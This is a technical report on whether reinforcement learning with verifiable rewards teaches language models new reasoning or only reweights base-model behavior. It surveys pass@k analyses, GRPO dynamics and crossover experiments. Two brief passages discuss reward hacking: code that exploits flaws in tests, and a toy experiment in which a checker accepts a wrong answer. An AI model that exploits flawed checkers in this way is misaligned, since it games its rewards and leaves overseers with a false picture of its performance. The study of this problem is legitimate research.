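# Whether RL fine-tuning of language models only reweights behaviors present in the base model

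## The question and what it takes to ask it precisely

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model writes several answers, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This training makes models much better at mathematics and code, but researchers disagree about why. Some think RLVR teaches new ways of reasoning, while others think it only reweights existing behaviors, meaning that the base model could already produce everything the trained model does and training only changes how often it does so.

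"Only reweights" can mean at least three things. One is true almost by definition, and the other two each need a different kind of evidence.

### Base models and the training loop

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of documents. As an example of what this demands, *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a text that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing that text correctly takes a grasp of long multiplication.

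A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. Given a question, it continues the text by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same question can get a correct solution on one try, a wrong one on another, and no solution on a third. Researchers therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over whole responses, which they call a policy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shifts that distribution. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Earlier reinforcement learning (RL) on language models usually took its reward from a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the same training objective but replaced that network with a program that checks responses.

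Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The model writes eight responses, each with a chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer), and two of them end in 408. The program gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the group's average is 0.25. The update makes the two correct responses more likely because they scored above the average, and the other six less likely because they scored below it. Training then continues with other questions. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and its advantage is its reward minus its group's average. If all eight responses had been wrong, none would have scored above the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Nobody shows the model a correct solution. It learns only from responses it has produced itself, which is why the reweighting view looks plausible before anyone runs an experiment.

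*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large run of this kind. The developers took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and at each training step drew 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A program scored the responses by comparing final answers with known ones or running the model's code against test cases, and a further rule rewarded responses for using the required layout. Over 10,400 steps, average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, and the model increasingly reviewed its steps and tried alternatives. The developers interpreted these changes as new reasoning patterns that nobody had explicitly taught.

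Many RLVR runs do not begin from a base model, which can change what their results mean, so this report calls the model a run begins from the starting model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used base models for its mathematics comparisons, but its code comparisons mostly used models that had already been fine-tuned. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) used as its main "base model" a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it had been trained on the responses of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. If further RL adds nothing new to such a model, the reason may be that the model had already learned behaviors that RL produced in DeepSeek-R1.

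### Counting attempts

Single-attempt accuracy can rise whether RL reweights existing behaviors or adds new ones. A model that used to solve a problem once in fifty tries and now solves it every time shows almost the same gain as a model that could never solve it before and now always does. To distinguish the two cases, researchers give the base and fine-tuned models many attempts at each problem. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct.

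*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied the measure to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. The paper includes three example problems on which a single sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Codex would almost always fail the third in a test that allows one sample per problem, but if attempts are independent, 100 samples give a 39% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 give more than 99%.

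Simply drawing k responses and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n for each problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that were correct, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all wrong. Take n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5. There are 252 ways to pick five responses from ten, and 126 of them leave out the single correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. A tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate, 0.1, and compute 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵, which gives only 0.41. On average the shortcut comes out too low, because the formula curves: an overestimate of the success rate raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

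A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, the algorithm behind the group comparison described above, gave an early sign that RL might raise accuracy without raising coverage. It tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after RL on two sets of mathematics problems. RL improved the accuracy of both single responses and a majority vote over several responses, but it did not improve pass@k. The paper concluded that RL had favored correct responses already among the model's likely ones and had not added "fundamental capabilities". This was not a pure test of RLVR on a base model, since the starting model had been instruction-tuned and the reward came from a learned network. The paper also suspected that its setup contributed to the result, because it reused questions from the instruction-tuning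 stage and sampled responses in a simple way. A year later, Yue and colleagues reported a stronger pattern across many models, in which the starting models overtook their RL-trained versions once each had enough attempts.

### Three meanings of "only reweights"

Read literally, the claim that RL only reweights behaviors present in the base model means that RL never enlarges the policy's support, the set of responses with probability above zero. This is nearly trivial, because a language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. An exponential is never zero, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite string of tokens. The support therefore includes responses that nobody will ever see. For example, a proof that needs ten tokens to which the model gives one chance in a million each has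 a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁰. Many sampling programs create true zeros by discarding unlikely tokens, but these come from the sampling settings and disappear when the settings are changed.

No experiment can test this literal claim, since a finite number of failures cannot distinguish zero from a very small number. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, accordingly call strict support "too weak for capability analysis". A definition of capability can have the same problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the problems it can solve at least once under unlimited resampling, and capability expansion as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of samples. With an unrestricted softmax, every problem that has a correct response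 within the allowed length lies inside both models' boundaries, so expansion could never happen. The definition becomes useful when it limits resampling to a specific number of samples.

If we limit the base model to a realistic number of attempts, the claim becomes that RL solves no problem the base model couldn't already solve within that limit. Most of the published dispute concerns this version. Li and Liu define a model's "accessible support" as the behaviors it can practically produce on a finite budget, and they reserve "capability creation" for training that changes this support. Wu and colleagues count the questions on which at least one of n responses passes the check. If each response independently succeeds with probability s, a question is counted with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so questions with s far below 1/n will usually look unsolvable. Repeated failure only puts an upper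 bound on s. After 1,024 independent failures, we can say with 95% confidence that s is below about 0.3%.

Tests of pass@k with large k bear directly on this claim if both models get the same budget and sampling settings. On a hard graph-coloring task, Wu and colleagues found that RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. Both the starting model and the trained one reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per question, so coverage did not change, but the gain matters greatly to anyone who wants a correct answer on the first try. Concentrating probability in this way on responses the starting model already produces is called sharpening.

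Reasonable choices of a realistic budget can differ widely, as the DeepSeek run shows. The run went through its questions about 1.6 times, so a typical question received roughly 26 rollouts. By that measure, a solution that appears once in 1,000 tries is out of reach. Over the whole run, however, the model produced more than five million rollouts. A habit useful on many questions, such as checking a result by substituting it back, could appear once in 100,000 responses and still occur about fifty times for training to reinforce. A per-question test with 1,000 attempts falls between these two budgets, so it may credit the starting model with solutions that training would never have found and miss rare habits that training had ample chance to find.

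The strongest version of the reweighting view is that RL teaches no new skill or strategy. Coverage can neither confirm nor refute this. Suppose a solution has fifty steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will get all fifty right about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the whole solution succeeds more than a third of the time. A test with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly show the problem as newly solvable, even though the model has learned no new step. Conversely, a model may replace lucky trial and error with a systematic method and still solve exactly the same problems as before.

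The answer also depends on how finely one divides skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes a model's ability to produce complete solutions from its ability to carry out each component separately. A model may reliably compute f(x) and g(x) but never write a correct f(g(x)). If RL makes it do so routinely, the model has learned a new combination of components it already had. Whether to call that a new skill is partly a matter of definition, but whether it happens is an empirical question. In Qu's view, the answer to the general question depends on the state of the model before training. RL can amplify complete solutions that the model already produces. If the model has only the components, it may learn to combine them, provided it sometimes samples a correct solution. If it lacks the components themselves, the checker has little to reward.

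Evidence about skills therefore has to come from experiments that measure more than final scores. Researchers can build artificial tasks in which they know what the model has learned, test components separately, check whether a trained ability carries over to unfamiliar problems, or examine what changed inside the network. They often don't know what an ordinary model was trained on. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a language model with published training data, notes that leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose makers disclose neither the pretraining text nor the mid-training text (narrower, reasoning-rich material that some models are trained on between pretraining and RL). A strategy that seems to come from RL in such a model may already have been in that text. The Olmo developers ran RLVR directly on their own base model and removed from the RL questions any overlap they found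 with the earlier training data.

### Why the answer matters

If RL only selects among behaviors that pretraining supplied, the pretraining text is the best guide to what a trained model will do, including in situations that RL never touched. *The persona selection model*, a post by Anthropic researchers, depends partly on this. It treats an AI assistant as something like a character that the model learned to simulate from human writing, and the researchers expect this account to be more complete the less a model learns during RL. If RL builds behavior that pretraining did not supply, then what is rewarded matters more. Rewarding code for passing tests also rewards code that exploits a flaw in the tests, and enough training could entrench that behavior however rare it was in the pretraining text. The post describes the question as poorly understood, citing one study in which models struggled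 to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The researchers also expect the case for pure selection to weaken as developers use more computation after pretraining. That computation had already grown substantially during 2025, according to Anthropic's short summary of the post, also titled *The persona selection model*.

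## How a reward update moves probability

Under ideal conditions, an RLVR update only reweights responses, and a short calculation gives the new probability of each one. In real training, some departures from this ideal make the update narrower than pure reweighting, while others let it reach responses that reweighting alone never would.

### The ideal update

Take a single question, and let q(y) be the probability that the current policy gives to the response y. The reward R(y) is 1 if the checking program accepts the response and 0 if it does not. The update should raise the average reward, but it should also keep the policy close to where it was, because the rollouts describe only the policy that produced them. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The ideal update picks the policy π that maximizes

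average reward under π − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ q).

Here KL(π ‖ q) is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over responses drawn from π. A larger β makes distance cheaper and so permits a bigger step. The solution, written q′, is

q′(y) = q(y) · e^(β·R(y)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The proof starts by rearranging the solution to get log q(y) = log q′(y) − β·R(y) + log Z. Substituting this into the KL term cancels the rewards and leaves (1/β) · (log Z − KL(π ‖ q′)). Only KL(π ‖ q′) depends on π. It is never negative and equals zero only when π = q′, so q′ is the best choice. Wu and colleagues also show that q′ is the closest to the old policy among all policies that succeed at least as often.

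With a right-or-wrong reward, the formula gives a simple rule for the success rate. Let p be the old probability of a correct response, summed over all correct responses. Then Z = 1 − p + p·e^β, and the new success probability is

p′ = p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β).

For p = 0.01 and β = 5, e^β is about 148.4, so one ideal step raises the probability of success from 0.01 to p′ = 1.484 / 2.474, or about 0.60. The step multiplies the odds of success by e^β, from 1:99 to about 3:2. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, accordingly writes the effect of the reward as a constant added to the log-odds.

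The step multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. Suppose the model's 1% is made up of an algebraic solution at 0.9% and a geometric one at 0.1%. The update multiplies both by about 60, to 54% and 6%, and the ratio stays at nine to one however many steps follow. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, call this a filter because it changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not how that total is divided among them. Since the probabilities of correct responses cannot sum to more than one, no series of steps can multiply them by more than 1/p. If ordinary solutions already succeed 1% of the time, a more elegant one that appears once in a billion responses can rise to at most one in ten million.

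Reweighting alone can still increase measured coverage. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p = 0.0001, it has a 2.5% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. One step with β = 5 raises p to about 0.015 and that chance to about 98%. The question would then probably count as newly solved, although the update only multiplied probabilities that were already above zero.

The ideal step exactly reweights each question's responses and never lowers p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in k attempts rises with p, so expected pass@k cannot fall at any k, as Wu and colleagues prove. Exact reweighting therefore cannot explain a fall in coverage after RL, such as the one Yue and colleagues measured.

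Exact reweighting can make responses either more or less varied. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. A step that multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine makes the two equally likely, and entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693. A second step of the same size raises the right answer's probability to 90%, and entropy falls back to 0.325.

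A KL penalty formalizes the idea that a trained model stays near its pretrained prior. Some runs subtract this penalty, which measures distance from a fixed copy of the starting model, from the reward. By the derivation above, the best policy under that objective is the starting model's distribution times e^(β·R(y)), divided by Z, however long the run lasts. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) restates this standard result for any reward and shows that using the model's own log-probability as the reward yields the distribution behind power sampling, a method that needs no training. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward approaches the starting model's distribution restricted to correct responses. With no penalty, which *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun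 and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard practice, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same maximum reward, and the path of training determines which of them the model approaches.

### What a group of rollouts can teach

The ideal update uses the reward of every possible response, but training sees only a few rollouts per question. GRPO draws a group of them and gives rollout i the advantage

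A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where r_i is the rollout's reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the 17 × 24 example, where two rollouts out of eight were correct, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Within a group the advantages always sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

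Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that at success rate p a correct rollout has advantage √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). With eight rollouts, a lone success gets +2.65, while each of seven successes gets only +0.38. Mroueh then solves an ideal version of GRPO with a KL penalty, in which the policy can be any distribution. The solution is again an exponential reweighting of the starting model, but its strength now also depends on the previous round's success rate. Roughly β/√(p(1−p)) replaces β, which is about ten times β when p is 0.01 and twice β when p is 0.5. GRPO's division thus changes how strongly each question affects the policy, but on its own it doesn't change the proportions among correct responses.

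When every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call these zero-advantage groups and design a curriculum to avoid them. The model also learns nothing when every rollout succeeds, so under GRPO it learns only from questions it gets right in some rollouts but not others.

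If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all eight in a group fail is (1 − p)^8. For p = 0.01 this is about 92%, so roughly one group in thirteen contains a success to reinforce. For p = one in a million, the first success takes about 125,000 groups on average. The groups of 16 in the DeepSeek-R1 run would halve that number, but a typical question in that run came up only once or twice. The ideal step with β = 5 would multiply the odds of success by 148 in both cases, but sampled training does not directly reinforce the rarer solution until a rollout produces it.

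Groups without a signal are common. He and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that every rollout received the same reward in 28% to 45% of groups. When successes are rare, most groups early in training contain no correct rollout. Across 245 training configurations, the share of groups without a signal early in training accounted for about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a similar pattern across checkpoints, with a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems whose rollouts all failed and its measure of relative performance. Neither correlation isolates the effect of the missing signal, because weak models and hard questions produce both more failed groups and lower scores.

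Even when a group does contain a success, the real update differs from the ideal one. The ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, including those that nobody sampled. GRPO can directly reinforce only the correct responses in its group, a distinction that *F-GRPO* (2026) builds into its analysis. In *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) work out that rewarding a sampled option lowers the scores of all its alternatives, including correct ones, before the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Averaged over many samples, an option's score changes in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of rare options barely change. Ordinary gradient ascent repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Li and colleagues describe the same effect there, with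 the likelier of two correct responses gaining probability faster.

The algebraic and geometric solutions show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, and its wrong answers were spread over a great many unlikely responses. If gradient ascent then raised total success from 1% to 60%, the probability of the geometric solution would fall from 0.1% to about 0.05%, whereas the ideal update would raise it to 6%.

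The model would still solve the question more often than before. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that if each question had its own independent policy and training followed the exact gradient, neither the success rate nor pass@k would ever fall on any question, although sampling small groups can cause temporary drops. The advantage of likelier responses can therefore explain why a model loses variety among its correct solutions, but a lasting loss of the ability to solve a problem requires training on some questions to affect others.

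### Learning on one question changes others

That connection exists because a language model uses the same parameters for every question. An update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of responses to questions that were not in the batch. Li and colleagues use an exact formula for this effect under gradient ascent. With N training questions, the log-probability of response y to question x changes at the rate

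(1/N) · Σ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ],

where the sum runs over all training questions x′, and each covariance is over responses y′ that the model gives to x′. The quantity K measures how similarly two responses depend on the parameters. It is positive when a small parameter change that raises the probability of one also tends to raise that of the other. Response y therefore gains from another question if the responses there that resemble it, in this sense, tend to earn the reward. If every question had separate parameters, K would be zero between questions and only the question's own term would remain.

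Because questions share parameters, a model can improve on a question whose own groups always fail. For example, it may learn on easier questions to check a result by substituting it back into the equation. If that habit raises success on a harder question from one in a million to one in a thousand, its groups will start to contain successes, and the question will then contribute to training. The 1/p ceiling does not apply to the initial gain, because that gain comes from training on other questions rather than from redistributing probability according to the harder question's own rewards.

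Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing in a system small enough that they could calculate every probability. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication questions, choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. Exact reweighting would preserve the accepted wrong answer's share of the total probability on the two accepted answers, which averaged about 13% before training. When each question had a different accepted wrong answer, the average share fell to 2.5%, because each such answer was rewarded on one question but rejected on the other 63, which lowered its probability. When all 64 questions had the same accepted wrong answer, the average share ended at 16%.

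That last figure is uncertain. The ten runs behind it ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%, and the learning rate affected whether the share rose or fell overall. But at every learning rate where training converged, a wrong answer ended with a larger share when the checker accepted it on more questions. In a control with separate parameters for each question, the number of questions made almost no difference. The experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the checker, but the formula does not depend on whether a rewarded response is correct, so a sound method that works on many questions should likewise gain over one that works on few.

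Sharing can also lower success on a question, which exact reweighting of that question's responses never does. Liu models the policy as a mixture of strategies, each with some chance of solving each question. Suppose a general strategy solves nine questions out of ten, a specialized strategy solves only the tenth, and the model uses each half the time. Reweighting the strategies exponentially by average reward, with β = 5, raises the general strategy's share to about 98%. Average single-attempt success rises from 50% to about 89%, but success on the tenth question drops from 50% to under 2%.

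Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some question that no other strategy can, any gain in average accuracy lowers success on at least one question. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every question, the language model can improve without such a loss. Liu then concludes that RL cannot widen the frontier of reasoning, but this conclusion rests on a theoretical model of training with a fixed list of strategies and fixed success rates, which excludes new or improved strategies by assumption.

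Measurements on real models also conflict with exact reweighting. Yang compared ProRL-1.5B, a small model with unusually long RL training, with its starting model. The starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. Exact reweighting with any positive β would have raised success on both. Yang found the same difference in each half of the trained model's attempts, so sampling luck is an unlikely explanation.

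### Small changes to tokens multiply

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Suppose a correct solution depends on 40 choices, such as whether to simplify an expression before substituting into it, and the model makes each one correctly half the time. Ignoring the other tokens, its probability of getting all 40 right is 0.5^40, or about 10⁻¹². If training raises the probability of each correct choice to 0.9, the probability of getting all 40 right becomes 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Making each correct choice 1.8 times as likely therefore makes the whole solution about 16 billion times as likely.

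Training could not achieve this by rewarding only full solutions, because at a probability of 10⁻¹² the first success would take about 125 billion groups of eight. But training on shorter questions can improve the same choices. The model solves a question that depends on only three of them 12.5% of the time, so about two-thirds of the groups for that question contain a success. Suppose training on such questions raises the probability of each choice to 0.9. If that improvement carries over to longer questions, which the arithmetic cannot guarantee, the success rate on a question with ten choices rises from about 0.1% to 35%. The rate on the question with 40 choices reaches 1.5%, and about one in nine of its groups then contains a success.

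GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not that token affected the outcome. Good choices still gain probability because they appear more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. In the three-choice example, each right choice appears in every correct rollout but in only 43% of wrong ones. The method is crude, and Yao and colleagues note that it also reinforces errors that the model made and then corrected before reaching a right answer.

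Clipping, GRPO's usual safeguard against large steps, also applies to each token separately. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction from its value when the model wrote the rollout, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the objective. The probability of the whole response can still change much more than that of any one token, because the changes multiply. If the fraction is 20%, then 40 tokens that each rise by the full amount multiply the probability of the response by nearly 1,500.

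Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the few puzzle tasks on which their RL-trained model kept a lead in coverage. In graph coloring, for example, a model may often choose suitable colors for individual points but rarely complete a valid coloring. Rewarding complete solutions could train it to combine the individual steps more reliably. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

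For whole responses, "sharpening" and "new" differ only in degree. The 40-choice solution had a positive probability before training, so strictly speaking, training only sharpened the distribution. Yet a billion samples from the base model would almost certainly have missed it, and after training it appears about once in 70 attempts. The probabilities of individual choices can show a more useful difference. If one of the 40 choices has a probability of one in a million, and training raises only the other 39 to 0.9, the full solution still appears only about once in 60 million attempts. Greater reliability on the other steps cannot make up for a required step that the model almost never takes.

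## Tests that give each model hundreds of attempts

The best-known evidence for the reweighting view comes from an April 2025 study by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They gave RL-trained models and their starting models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up with tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually moved ahead. Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* describes the plot of the two models' success rates crossing as the central exhibit of the debate.

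### Models, problems and sampling

For mathematics, the study relied mainly on SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained by RL directly from base models. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. The study also tested two models from other groups, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, as further checks. The problems ranged from grade-school word problems in GSM8K, through MATH500 and the university-level Minerva set, to competition problems from OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

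The main coding comparison used Coder-R1, whose starting model was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of programming problems with unit tests. For visual reasoning, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on two other sets after removing their multiple-choice questions.

Both models in each pair got the same prompts and the same sampling temperature, 0.6. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before the softmax, so at 0.6 each token's probability is raised to the power 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and then rescaled. This makes likely tokens likelier, so the base model's distribution in these tests was already somewhat sharper than the one pretraining produced. The researchers chose 0.6 because both models performed best there. Above 1.0, the base model's text became less coherent and its scores dropped, while the trained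 model's scores hardly changed.

The researchers drew 128 responses per problem for GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 for the two smaller competition sets, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. They used the pass@k formula of Chen and colleagues, but the largest k they plotted equaled the number of responses drawn. At that k, the formula gives 1 for a problem with any correct response and 0 for a problem with none. The right-hand end of each curve therefore shows the number of problems solved at least once, so a single lucky response can add a problem to the total. The formula's averaging reduces the effect of luck only at smaller k.

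### The crossing curves

On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model beat its base model at k = 1, but at k = 128 the base model was about 9 points ahead. The other mathematics comparisons showed a similar pattern. According to Yue and colleagues, the base models caught up "across all benchmarks and LLM families without exception", though at different values of k.

The coding and visual tests gave similar results. Coder-R1 solved more programming problems than its starting model with one attempt per problem, but fewer with 128 attempts (k = 128). By then its pass rate had leveled off, while the starting model's was still rising. The coding result is useful evidence because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

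A higher curve for the base model at large k supports the claim that RL did not expand coverage, and also the stronger claim that RL reduced it. The reweighting view predicts the first for problems that the base model never solves. It does not predict the second, because exact reweighting of a question's responses can only raise its success rate. The study's own training runs show that one claim can be true without the other.

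### Coverage during training

To track coverage over time, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and, for different material, on MATH500. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
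|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Over the whole run, pass@1 on the training problems more than quadrupled, from 9.9 to 42.5, while pass@256 on the test problems fell from 69.1 to 63.9, a net loss of about 43 problems. Coverage also fell on the training problems, although one might expect rewarding correct answers to preserve it there.

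Most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy came before most of the loss in coverage. In the first 150 steps, accuracy on the test problems rose by 14.9 points and coverage fell by only 0.8. In the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by another 3.2 points and coverage fell by another 4.4. On MATH500, coverage was a point higher after 150 steps than before training, and fell below the base model's only later.

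Repetition may explain some of this. Each step used 128 problems, so 450 steps went through the 2,000 training problems almost 29 times, compared with about 1.6 times in the DeepSeek-R1 run. After 150 steps the model did about equally well on training and test problems, but by the end it was 14 points better on the training problems, which suggests that much of what it learned late in the run did not carry over to new problems.

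A model can also start solving new problems while its total falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through 20 passes over the training data. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but by the end it could no longer solve some of these. Pass@256 could still fall because the model lost more problems than it gained. The table above gives only totals, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happened in the run on Omni-MATH.

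### Which problems changed

Yue and colleagues plotted how many Minerva problems the 7-billion-parameter models solved at each success rate, from 0% to 100%. After RL, fewer problems had low success rates such as 10% or 20%, and many more had rates near 100%. This shift accounts for the higher average score, and sharpening would be expected to produce it. But the number of problems with a success rate of zero also went up, which exact reweighting would not cause.

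Second, they listed the problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, one of the coding sets, the starting model solved 23 and Coder-R1 solved 20. Coder-R1 missed four of those 23 and solved one that its starting model had missed.

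On AIME 2024, the base model failed to solve only seven problems, presumably the hardest, so RL had only those to add. The base model was the only one to solve four problems, and the RL model solved none that the base model missed. If each of those four had been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, the base model would have gotten all four one time in sixteen. On LiveCodeBench, the split was four to one in the starting model's favor, and a result at least that favorable to it would happen about one time in five. Because these lists are so short, they are weak evidence on their own. They are more persuasive alongside the curves, which show the same direction on larger sets of problems.

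The one new coding problem doesn't prove a new ability either, since the base model may have missed it by chance. Still, the example contradicts the unqualified claim on the study's web page that the RL model cannot solve a problem if the base model can't. In their December 2025 conference talk, Yue and colleagues said more carefully that there are "very few problems" that only the RL model solves.

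Four other problems seemed solvable only after RL until the starting model was given more attempts. The AceReason-Nemotron paper had reported that its RL-trained model solved four AIME 2024 problems that the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model and found correct solutions to three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and to the fourth after 5,120. However, the starting model had itself been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a base model.

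### Correct answers and correct reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A base model that gives many different answers might therefore gain coverage through luck, and the researchers took several steps to check for this.

The researchers first had the base model answer the AIME 2024 problems directly, without a chain of thought, many times. They removed problems it answered correctly in some attempts but fewer than 5%, treating these as guessable. They kept problems it often answered correctly this way, assuming they were easy. The curves for the two models looked much as before on the 18 of 30 problems that remained.

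Next they read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. The base model had reached the right answer on seven of them. They set one aside as ambiguous because the response skipped steps, and found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the other six. The RL-trained model had reached the right answer on six, with at least one valid chain for four. In the visual tests, each model had at least one valid chain for seven of eight hard problems. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show that many of the base model's rare successes involved valid reasoning.

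One response that the study prints as a correct example shows how hard this is to judge. In the problem, a town has 900 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all own a bag of candy hearts. Exactly 437 people own two of these things and exactly 234 own three. The task is to find how many own all four. The possessions add up to 2,024, and leaving out one per person leaves 1,124. The people with two things account for 437 of these and the people with three account for 468, which leaves 219. Each person with all four accounts for three, so 73 people own all four.

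The base model's first attempt gave a negative number of people. It discarded this result as impossible and started again, reached the false equation 900 = 1924, and then tried a third approach, which gave 73. The final calculation gives the total number of possessions as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of 437 and 468 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, but the errors cancel because the calculation subtracts one from the other.

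The response supports the study in one respect, since it shows a model without RL training noticing mistakes and changing its approach. It is weaker evidence that the model could carry out the solution, but a program that checks only the final answer would still give it full reward.

### How likely the trained model's responses were before training

Coverage shows which problems a model solves, but a trained model might solve old problems in new ways. To test this, Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts a given text. For a response of T tokens to a question x, it is

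perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where yₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over all T tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Lower values mean that the text is more predictable.

The researchers picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, drew 16 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B and from its RL-trained version, and computed the perplexity of every response under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range covered by the base model's own. This means the base model already predicted the trained model's responses well, as expected if RL sharpens the base model's distribution. The researchers concluded that all the trained model's reasoning paths are already present in that distribution.

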